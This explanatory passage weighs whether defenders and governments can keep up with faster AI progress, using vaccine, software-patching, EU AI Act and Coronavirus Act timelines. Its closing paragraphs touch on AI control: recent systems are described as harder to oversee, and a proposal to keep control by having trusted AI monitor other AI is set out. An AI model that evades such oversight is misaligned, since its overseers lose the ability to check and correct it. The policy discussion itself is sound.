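Chan and colleagues illustrate this by comparing software with vaccines. Attacks on computers and defences against them are both largely digital, so AI might speed up both equally. In biology, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later, so AI that designed it instantly would have saved only about two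 days.

Software defence looks more promising. Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal software vulnerabilities during its training delay, according to UA.News. But once a developer has repaired a flaw, every organisation that uses the software still has to install the repair, and attackers can target any that haven't. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that human procedures can slow defenders down even in software defence.

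Defenders can also benefit from using a new system before attackers get an equally good one. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by about four months. If AI progress became ten times faster and the gap in ability stayed the same, that delay would shrink to about 12 days. If the delay stayed at four months, the leading companies' advantage would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Defenders with access to the best systems would have a large advantage, but so would anyone at those companies who wanted to misuse them.

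AI could also save some time in lawmaking. The EU took 32 months to agree on the AI Act and another eight to bring it into force. Companies then had a year before the duties for general-purpose models applied, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. Even if AI had made all the drafting and negotiation instant, those last 24 months would have remained because legislators chose to include them, leaving time for six doublings at the four-month pace.

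Governments can move much faster in an emergency. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on March 19, 2020, and the Act became law on March 25. Those six days are shorter than even a weekly doubling time. But officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, which is good evidence for preparing AI laws in advance. Nearly everyone also agreed that there was an emergency. A sudden jump in AI research inside one company might not produce the same agreement, because the public can't see a laboratory's internal results the way it could see hospitals filling up.

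Officials who rely on AI also need a way to check its advice. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. If a government acts within hours on recommendations nobody has time to examine, it reacts faster only by giving up some control.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, hopes people can stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and keep ahead of it. As thezvi notes, this would require a cap on the rate of progress so that the defensive AI could keep up, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.
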